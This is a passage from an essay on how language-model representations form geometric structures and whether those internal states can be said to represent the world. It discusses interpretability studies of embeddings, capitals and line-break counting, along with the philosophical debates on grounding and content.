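Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show that much simpler systems produce the same kinds of shape. They studied word embeddings, in which training gives each word a single vector using nothing but how often pairs of words occur near each other. For the months of the year, the argument goes like this:

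1. For each pair of months, compare how often the two words occur together with how often they would if they occurred independently. In real text, the answer depends almost entirely on how many months apart they are, so April is to May as October is to November.
2. Put the answers in a table with twelve rows and twelve columns. Each row is the row above it, shifted along by one place.
3. The main patterns in any table of this sort are waves that fit into the year a whole number of times.
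4. Training gives the words coordinates that follow these waves. If *t* is the number of the month, its coordinates are *a*₁cos(2π*t*/12), *a*₁sin(2π*t*/12), *a*₂cos(4π*t*/12), *a*₂sin(4π*t*/12) and so on.

In real text, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between them, so *a*₁ > *a*₂ > *a*₃, and so on. The first two coordinates therefore matter most, and they put the months in a circle, like the hours on a clock. The later coordinates add ripples. Years don't wrap round as months do, so they form an open curve. If the association between place names depends on the distance between the places, the names form a curved sheet, and a linear probe can read latitude and longitude from it. Karkada and colleagues found close matches to these predictions in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

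They then deleted all the data on how often the names of months occur near each other. The eleven months they analysed (they left out "May") still formed a circle in the right order. They attribute this to the many other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so how often a month occurs with such words indicates its place in the year. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from one to seventeen were not.

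So a circle of months or a map of cities in a language model does not by itself require an explanation beyond word counts. The match is still not a coincidence, because the counts themselves have the pattern of the calendar. The proofs apply only to embeddings that give each word one fixed vector, whereas in a large language model a word's vector depends on context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the models' states for the months become more circular from layer to layer, and Karkada and colleagues say they don't yet have a theory of this.

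### From countries to capitals

Word embeddings were already known to have another kind of structure. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a result close to the vector for "Rome". The step from a country to its capital is roughly the same for each country.

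*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests whether a language model takes such steps when it answers questions. As this type of model processes a token, each layer adds vectors to a running total, and the final total determines the prediction. Researchers can decode the total early to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. When Merullo and colleagues asked GPT2-Medium for the capital of Poland, the total decoded as "Poland" just before part of layer 19 added its vector and as "Warsaw" just afterwards.

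They saved that vector and inserted it while the model was processing nonsense such as "table mug free China", repeated several times. Nothing in the text suggests a capital, and without the intervention the model would predict "China". When they replaced the usual outputs of the same component in layers 18 to 23 with the vector, the model predicted "Beijing".

Across the world's countries, the vector raised the correct capital on average from about tenth place in the model's list of predictions to about third, and it put the capital first in 21.3% of cases. In about 37% of cases it had no real effect. Merullo and colleagues suspect the model had never learned a strong link between some of the less frequently mentioned countries and their capitals. The same method had a weaker effect on capitals in a larger model, GPT-J.

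The successes are still informative, because the inserted vector was the same every time. It can't have specified Beijing for China and some other city for another country, so the difference must have come from the state it was added to. In terms of the definition, *R* is "differs by roughly this vector from" and *S* is "is the capital of". Unlike changing a single date unit, this experiment tests a relation between states. But adding the vector put the right capital first only about a fifth of the time, so this step is probably just part of how the model answers such questions.

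### Counting characters to end a line

A much more complete case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Old emails, court judgments and computer code often have a maximum line width, so a model continuing such a text has to predict a new line whenever the next word won't fit. A person can see the margin, but the model receives only a list of numbers identifying the tokens, and these numbers don't specify how many characters each token contains.

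In one test, each line of text has a limit of 50 characters, and the last line so far reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, which leaves room for eight more. The next word, "aluminum", takes ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the line's maximum length and the length of a word it hasn't yet produced.

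The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character position from 1 to 150, they averaged the model's activity over all tokens at that position in a line. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these 150 averages, and within them the averages formed a twisting curve, like a helix. The model tracks its position in the line by where its activity lies on this curve.

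A linear probe predicted the count with an *R*² of 0.985, but such a probe measures progress in just one direction, so it can succeed even when the counts lie along a curve. On a spiral staircase, for example, your height is enough to work out how many steps you have climbed, although your path is a helix. Gurnee and Tegmark's dates probably lie along a curve too. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses their data to fit a curve to a Llama-2 model's representations of the release dates of almost 30,000 works.

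The curve preserves the order of the counts and keeps nearby counts close together, but it doesn't preserve larger differences. As you move along the curve away from a given count, similarity to that count falls, becomes negative and then partly recovers, because the curve bends back on itself. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a compromise. A straight line would have to be extremely long to keep 150 neighbouring counts distinguishable, while a separate dimension for each count would use up too much of the activation space. The match is also coarser for high counts, where the model's states cover wider ranges.

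The model has a second curve for the width of the line. It compares the two curves using attention heads, components that match the state at the current token against states at earlier tokens and pass on information from those that fit. Certain heads rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly greater width, which makes the match strong near the end of the line. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best matches rise from about 0.25 before the rotation to almost 1 after it. Another head, chosen at random from the same layer, produced almost no pattern.

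Because the rotation is the same for every width, the head relies on how the points are related along the two curves. If the code were arbitrary, the head would need something like a lookup table with a separate entry for each count. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together can.

The last step is to check whether the next word fits. The model's states for the number of characters left and for the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular directions. If you plot one against the other, all the cases where the word is too long lie on the same side of a diagonal line, so the model only needs to detect which side a given case falls on.

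The researchers checked this account with interventions. Removing the activity in the dimensions that contain the curve made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the example about aluminium, they subtracted the average activity for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they altered only the six dimensions. Shifting the model's estimate of the number of characters left also changed its prediction.

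The researchers also found a kind of optical illusion. The symbols "@@" appear in files that record changes to computer code, where they can mark a new place to start counting. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the example without changing the length of the line, attention heads that normally respond to the previous line break also responded to the symbols, and the model no longer predicted the break correctly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the few that seriously disrupted the prediction mostly came from code.

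This is strong evidence of exploited structure. The heads respond to relations between points on the curves, and when the researchers moved the model's state to the wrong point, it broke lines in the wrong places. Word counts can't be the whole explanation, since no word stands for being 42 characters into a line and the model has to work that out each time. But this is one model doing one task, which the researchers chose partly because the model does it well, and they didn't establish how it settles on a width when earlier lines differ in length. They also report making little progress at first, when they used only probes and interventions, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately, such as a mixture of position and line width.

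### Good predictions without the expected structure

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the motions of the planets accurately by treating their orbits as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

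The researchers simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a network on the sequences of positions. It predicted orbits well, even in solar systems it hadn't encountered. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on a planet at each point. If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's law, those examples should have been enough for it to get the rest right, but its force predictions were inaccurate. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described these predictions, they got nonsensical laws that differed between parts of the data.

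The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so Kepler's ellipses would have been enough for perfect predictions, and the original task didn't require the network to represent force. The test also measures the network's behavior after further training, so it doesn't rule out that some of the network's activity corresponded to force but the extra training didn't use it. Still, the test shows that accurate predictions are poor evidence for any structure that isn't needed to make them.

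Vafa and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Other researchers had used probes to read the position of the pieces from the activity of such networks. But when Vafa and colleagues gave networks like these new tasks, the networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves, even if the pieces were in different places. If both the board and the list of legal moves can be read from a network's activity, probing can't show which one the network relies on.

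*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolve without a fixed target. The other learned to copy the finished picture by the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error. The picture shows each network's output for every possible input, so the two networks behave identically.

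Each internal unit's activity across all the pixels also forms a picture, so the researchers can see how each network builds up the skull. The evolved network is fairly orderly. A network of this kind can make a face symmetrical with a single unit that responds to distance from the midline, so changing one weight alters both sides together. Kumar and colleagues call the other network fractured and entangled. It uses several disconnected pieces to handle what could be a single feature, and those pieces also affect unrelated parts of the picture. When the researchers varied the weights, the evolved network was far better at producing sensible variations on the skull.

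Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models are fractured in this way too, but they present this as a hypothesis, and networks that each draw one picture are very limited evidence for it. The orderly curves in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that the hypothesis doesn't hold for everything such models do. But the two skull networks show that someone could know every output a network would ever give and still be wrong about the structure inside it.

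## When a network's internal states can be said to represent the world

Suppose the workshop stores the length of its 2-metre rod on a computer, in centimetres, as the binary digits 11001000. Each digit is stored as an electric charge that is present or absent. Nothing in the computer's memory is two metres long, and the pattern of digits doesn't track length in any obvious way. For example, 127 cm is 01111111 and 128 cm is 10000000, so adding one centimetre changes all eight digits.

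The digits still represent a length because of what people do with them. A programmer set aside this part of the memory for a length in centimetres, the carpenter typed in her measurement, and the program uses the number to calculate whether the rod will fit in a van. In a different program, the same eight digits could represent a shade of grey.

A structural match can be found here, but it can't be what makes these digits about a length. The computer can subtract one stored number from another, and the result is positive exactly when the first rod is longer than the second. But engineers built the circuits to suit the code, and they could have chosen another code and built other circuits. The match also works equally well for lengths, prices and shades of grey.

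Nobody decides what the internal states of a trained network stand for. Its developers choose the training data and the measure of error, and the training process sets the weights. Gurnee and Tegmark found activity in Llama-2 that corresponded to latitude, but no programmer had assigned it that meaning. People have conventions for what the words that go into and come out of a language model mean, but not for the thousands of numbers computed in between. It is an open question what determines the content of those numbers, if they have any.

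### The octopus

The question is especially hard for a language model that has only received text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between form and what people intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

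Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages along an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

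Bender and Koller put a similar request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give much better answers to requests for help with a bear. This weakens the prediction that a system trained on text would eventually reveal its lack of understanding, although chatbots are usually trained on human feedback as well. Better answers don't settle whether "coconut" refers to anything when the system uses it, because A could be supplying the meaning of a good reply just as she did with a bad one.

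Williams points out that the octopus story is strictly about understanding a language, but it raises the same doubt about internal states. That doubt is most persuasive if a state can be about coconuts only through causal contact with them. Structural resemblance seems to offer another way, because the octopus's internal states might match the pattern of relations among coconuts, ropes and islands even if it has never come across them. In a 2025 paper, Williams asks whether such a match could give a text-only model states that are about the world.

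### A match with the world or with the text

Williams thinks that a structural match between a network's states and part of the world does little by itself to show that the network represents that part, because the match could have two other explanations. It could be a coincidence, since structural matches are easy to find. Or the network could match something else that itself matches the world. For example, people use the names of similar colours in similar contexts, so a network that has only learned how people use "turquoise" and "navy" will also match the colours as a side effect.

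Karkada and colleagues' work makes it a serious possibility that the resemblance is a side effect of patterns in the text, since word counts alone can produce a circle of months or a map of cities. But being closer to the network isn't enough to make the text what the network represents. What you see matches the room only because the light on your retinas does, and few people would conclude that you see your retinas. Field's account has the same problem, since the carpenter's thought about the rod has many other causes and something has to select the right one.

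Williams uses the conditions for exploited structure to determine which resemblances count as representation. The network's processing must be sensitive to the relations among its states, and its success must depend on those relations matching the world.

He cites Merullo and colleagues' experiment with countries and capitals as evidence of sensitivity. He speculates that a model whose prompt mentions France and Paris might work out the step from one to the other and then take the same step from Poland. He also thinks researchers need separate evidence for each kind of relation, because a network that adds vectors in this way might still not use, say, the distances between points. The curves that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines are stronger evidence of sensitivity. But the number of characters in a line is a fact about the text, so those curves don't help to show that a model represents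 anything beyond the text.

The condition about success is supposed to connect the structure with the world. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to the distances between its patterns, they don't represent asteroids, because asteroids don't affect how well the frog does. But Poland doesn't obviously affect how well a language model does, either. The model takes in text and produces text, and whether it succeeds depends on how we describe its task.

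### When Poland moves its capital

We can describe the model as answering questions about capitals or as predicting the most likely next word. Usually the same answer succeeds under both descriptions. To separate them, Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków. Hardly anyone has heard the news, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model does too, because nobody has retrained it. It now fails at naming the capital but still succeeds at predicting what people write.

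Williams decides between these tasks by looking at how the model came to behave as it does. Following Shea, he counts an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped establish or preserve the behaviour. Frogs still snap at small black things in the air because many of those things were flies, which fed them, so a frog succeeds when it catches a fly but not when it catches a speck of dirt. Learning from feedback can set a standard of success, as evolution did for the frog.

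Language models usually learn in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable, even if the text is false. According to Williams, a model with only this training therefore has the task of predicting likely text, and "Warsaw" still counts as a success after the move.

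Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose which of two answers they prefer, often judging how helpful, honest and harmless each one is. A separate network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the model's further training. Williams argues that this process selects against false answers because of what they mean. A model trained this way can have the task of answering truthfully, in which case answering "Warsaw" is a failure.

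A model with only pre-training may still represent more than text. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might first compute a country's real capital and then output a different city. Teachers often use the right answer to predict the wrong ones their pupils will give. But the model might also go directly from "Poland" to "Warsaw" using only word statistics.

Williams proposes an experiment to find out whether a model's states represent countries' capitals or word statistics. The city that people mention most often with a country isn't always its capital, and he suggests Sydney and Lagos as likely examples. Researchers could adjust the states to match either the real capitals or the word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Better performance would mean better predictions of text for a model with only pre-training,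 and more true answers for one trained on ratings.

The closest thing to this that he discusses is a 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the state for a city such as Tokyo towards or away from the position the probe gave for its real coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and pushing it closer helped slightly.

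On Williams's account, Chen and colleagues should have measured success by how likely the answers were, not by whether they were true, because neither model had learned from human ratings. He also notes that they didn't test the effect of changing how well the internal states match word statistics. So the experiment shows that the position of the internal state for a city matters, but not that this is because it matches the Earth's surface. In the abstract of the published version, Williams calls it a "live empirical possibility" that text-based models represent the world through structure, provided that researchers can rule out more deflationary accounts of what their states represent.

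### Whether human ratings reach the world

The contrast between the two kinds of training seems too sharp. Williams says that pre-training rewards likely text because the algorithm responds to the words whether or not they are true. But ratings depend on what the raters believe, so if they all wrongly thought that Kraków was the capital, training would reward "Kraków". And in both kinds of training, the fact reaches the model through people. The people who wrote the training texts mostly wrote "Warsaw" because it was the capital, and raters approve of it for the same reason.

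The remaining difference is that nobody evaluates the meaning of the model's answers in pre-training, whereas a rater has to understand an answer and compare it with what she knows or can look up. Ratings therefore depend on an answer's meaning, but they depend on its truth only as far as the raters are reliable. Training can sometimes avoid this limit with a direct test, such as running a program the model has written and rewarding the model only if the program works.

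Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also think that ratings can give a model's states content about the world. They discuss Grindrod's objection that it is odd for a relatively marginal procedure to make this difference when models are already impressive without it. They reply that how impressive a system is and whether its states have content are separate questions.

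I think that reply is right, and biology has similar cases. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds fly, and they gained a new function because natural selection began to preserve them for a new reason. Similarly, a state that arose in pre-training could gain new content if later training preserved it because it led to true answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a stranger consequence of relying on history. Suppose someone fills a new network with random weights and happens to get an exact copy of a trained chatbot. The copy would have the same internal structure and give the same answers. They hold that its states would represent nothing, because no history makes some of its answers correct and others mistaken, though even a little further training could begin to change this. Yet if the copy told you that the capital of France is Paris, you could rely on its answer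 as safely as on the original's. Anyone who wants content to help predict a network's behaviour may find it hard to accept that two networks can differ in content without differing in what they will do next.

### Content from causes

Coelho Mollo and Millière's own theory doesn't require structural resemblance. They think a state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. Texts carry information about the world because their writers had seen, measured or heard about the things in it. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we have learned of it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain of information, rather like the speakers who pass on the name "Cicero" in the account of names that Field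 drew on.

Williams doubts that the chain carries the right information. Smoke usually means there is a fire nearby, but people often write "coconut" when there isn't a coconut in sight, and they also write about imaginary and future things. This is a good objection to the idea that the word signals the presence of a coconut, but it is less convincing for lasting facts, such as that coconuts grow on palm trees, because texts largely agree on these wherever they were written.

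Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes select states for the information they carry about the world. Descriptions of situations vastly outnumber the situations themselves, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences.

One example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activation space that correspond to whether a square is empty, held by the player whose turn it is, or held by the opponent. When they changed the activations to switch a piece from one side to the other, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses information about the board, though Vafa and colleagues found that such networks don't always rely on the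 whole board in new tasks.

However, the list of moves determines where the pieces are, just as a line's text determines its character count. A network can therefore work out the board position from its input alone, whereas it can't work out from old texts whether Warsaw is still the capital of Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider games a special case because games have explicit rules and a fixed set of pieces and positions.

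An account of representation could appeal to both causes and structure. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory locates some of a model's content in directions and distances in its activation space, but suggests that other representations are purely nominal, with no meaningful structural relation to what they represent. Something other than resemblance would have to fix the content of these representations, as it does for code words.

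### Content from interpreters, or none at all

On another view, what a network's states represent depends on the purposes of the people who study or use it. According to Williams, Harding is content to stipulate the task rather than look for one that doesn't depend on human interpretation. If you use a model to look up cities, you can ask whether a state carries information about where they are, and whether removing it makes the answers less accurate. If you instead use the model to study how people write, the same state may represent a pattern in their writing.

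This view fits how researchers often work, and it allows the accidental copy of a chatbot to have as much content as the original. It also makes a trained network much more like the programmed computer, with its users in the programmer's role. But it can't explain how the users' own thoughts get their content, for the reason Haugeland gave about the word "horse". Someone who only wants to understand a chatbot may not need that explanation, but on this view the chatbot's states aren't about cities independently of us.

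Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, argue that even the words a language model produces are meaningless. The same words can express different things, as "bank" can refer to a river's edge or a business. They argue that only a speaker's intentions can determine which is meant, and that language models have no such intentions.

Even if this is right about outputs, internal states could still have content. A model's state for "May" depends on whether the context shows that it is a month, so something inside the model distinguishes different uses of the word, whether or not this amounts to an intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also claim that models trained on text have no information about the things words refer to. The uranium example is a reasonable answer, since people learn a lot about things from text.

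Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how a representation connects with things in the world. But he thinks no one has yet explained how a language model's states could have such a connection. Anyone who goes further and says that training can't create the connection has to explain why training can't do for a network what evolution and learning do for an animal. One obvious difference is that an animal may die if it gets things badly wrong, whereas a chatbot loses nothing by giving a wrong answer.

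A critic can also accept that a language model has one kind of meaning and deny only that its states refer to things in the world. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics*, distinguishes inferential semantics from referential semantics. On an inferential view, a word's meaning depends on its links with other words, as "bachelor" is linked with "unmarried". A language model could have this kind of meaning without any of its states referring to bachelors. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such links may be enough for "and", whose meaning is plausibly just its role in reasoning. They don't think the links are enough for words like "dog", because links among words don't connect any of those words to actual dogs.

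### Cameras, robots and tools

In 2026 many AI systems take in images, control robots or use software tools, so the octopus is no longer a good model for all of them. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images alone don't give a system content about the world. CLIP, for example, learns to match images with their captions. This links its state for the word "dog" with its state for a picture of a dog, but leaves open what connects the second state with dogs. Although a photograph depends on the animal more directly than a description does, training rewards CLIP only for matching images and captions correctly, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear reason for training to select states that represent anything beyond the images and captions.

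Giving a network a body isn't enough either. If engineers attach a trained language model to a robot that carries out its commands, the model's states don't gain new content just because another part of the machine moves.

The case is stronger when training connects what a system perceives with what it does. In a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, written after their paper appeared in its final form in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series models from the company Physical Intelligence. Training for such models combines images and language with records of the robot's movements and of the position of its own body. If training preserves a state because it helps the robot to pick up a cup, success depends on where the cup is, whatever anyone believes or writes about it. (A robot that only learns to copy recorded movements is a weaker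 case, because the standard is then what somebody did.)

Tools make it harder to say which part of a system has the content. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, and a chatbot asked to name the capital searches the web and answers "Kraków". Without the search, the model would still answer "Warsaw". Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such cases belongs to the model, to a component such as a planner, or to the whole system over time. It seems reasonable to say that the whole system represents the capital correctly while the model's stored information is out of date.

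They also warn that a network's contents may not match human concepts, a difficulty that arose early in the research on line breaks. A probe for latitude, for instance, might succeed because latitude correlates with something else the model represents, such as climate or language.

### Red, long and what it is like

None of these authors applies Locke's distinction between colour and shape to language models, but the way such models learn suggests that it has no obvious counterpart in their inputs. When you see a square red tile, you get ideas of both square and red, and Locke thought that only the idea of square resembles its cause. A model trained on text receives the words "red" and "square" as numbers that identify tokens, and neither number resembles what its word stands for.

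Text can describe colours with numbers, just as it can describe lengths. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave language models a few colour words with numerical codes and tested whether the models could learn to map such words to colours. Texts might still preserve the relations among lengths better than those among colours, or the other way round. That would only be a difference in how much structure each set of words preserves, whereas Locke distinguished ideas that have something in common with their causes from ideas that don't.

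Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a model might get access to a property such as shape more directly from images than from language. Images bring back part of the contrast between shape and colour, since a digital photograph of the tile has a square patch in its grid of pixels, while it records the redness as three numbers for each pixel. But the computer also stores the grid as a long list of numbers, as in Kosslyn's example, so nothing in its memory need be square. Relations among the pixels preserve the shape, and the colour numbers also preserve relations, such as which of two patches is brighter. Shape and colour are therefore in much the same position with respect to resemblance, as Berkeley and Putnam thought they were in us.

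For Locke, an idea was something a mind perceives, but a match between a network's states and the relations among colours is not by itself evidence that the network experiences colour. The workshop's voltages match the order of the rods, and nobody thinks a voltmeter feels anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a system can have states with content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The study of people with aphantasia suggests that even in people, information in the brain doesn't guarantee the corresponding experience.
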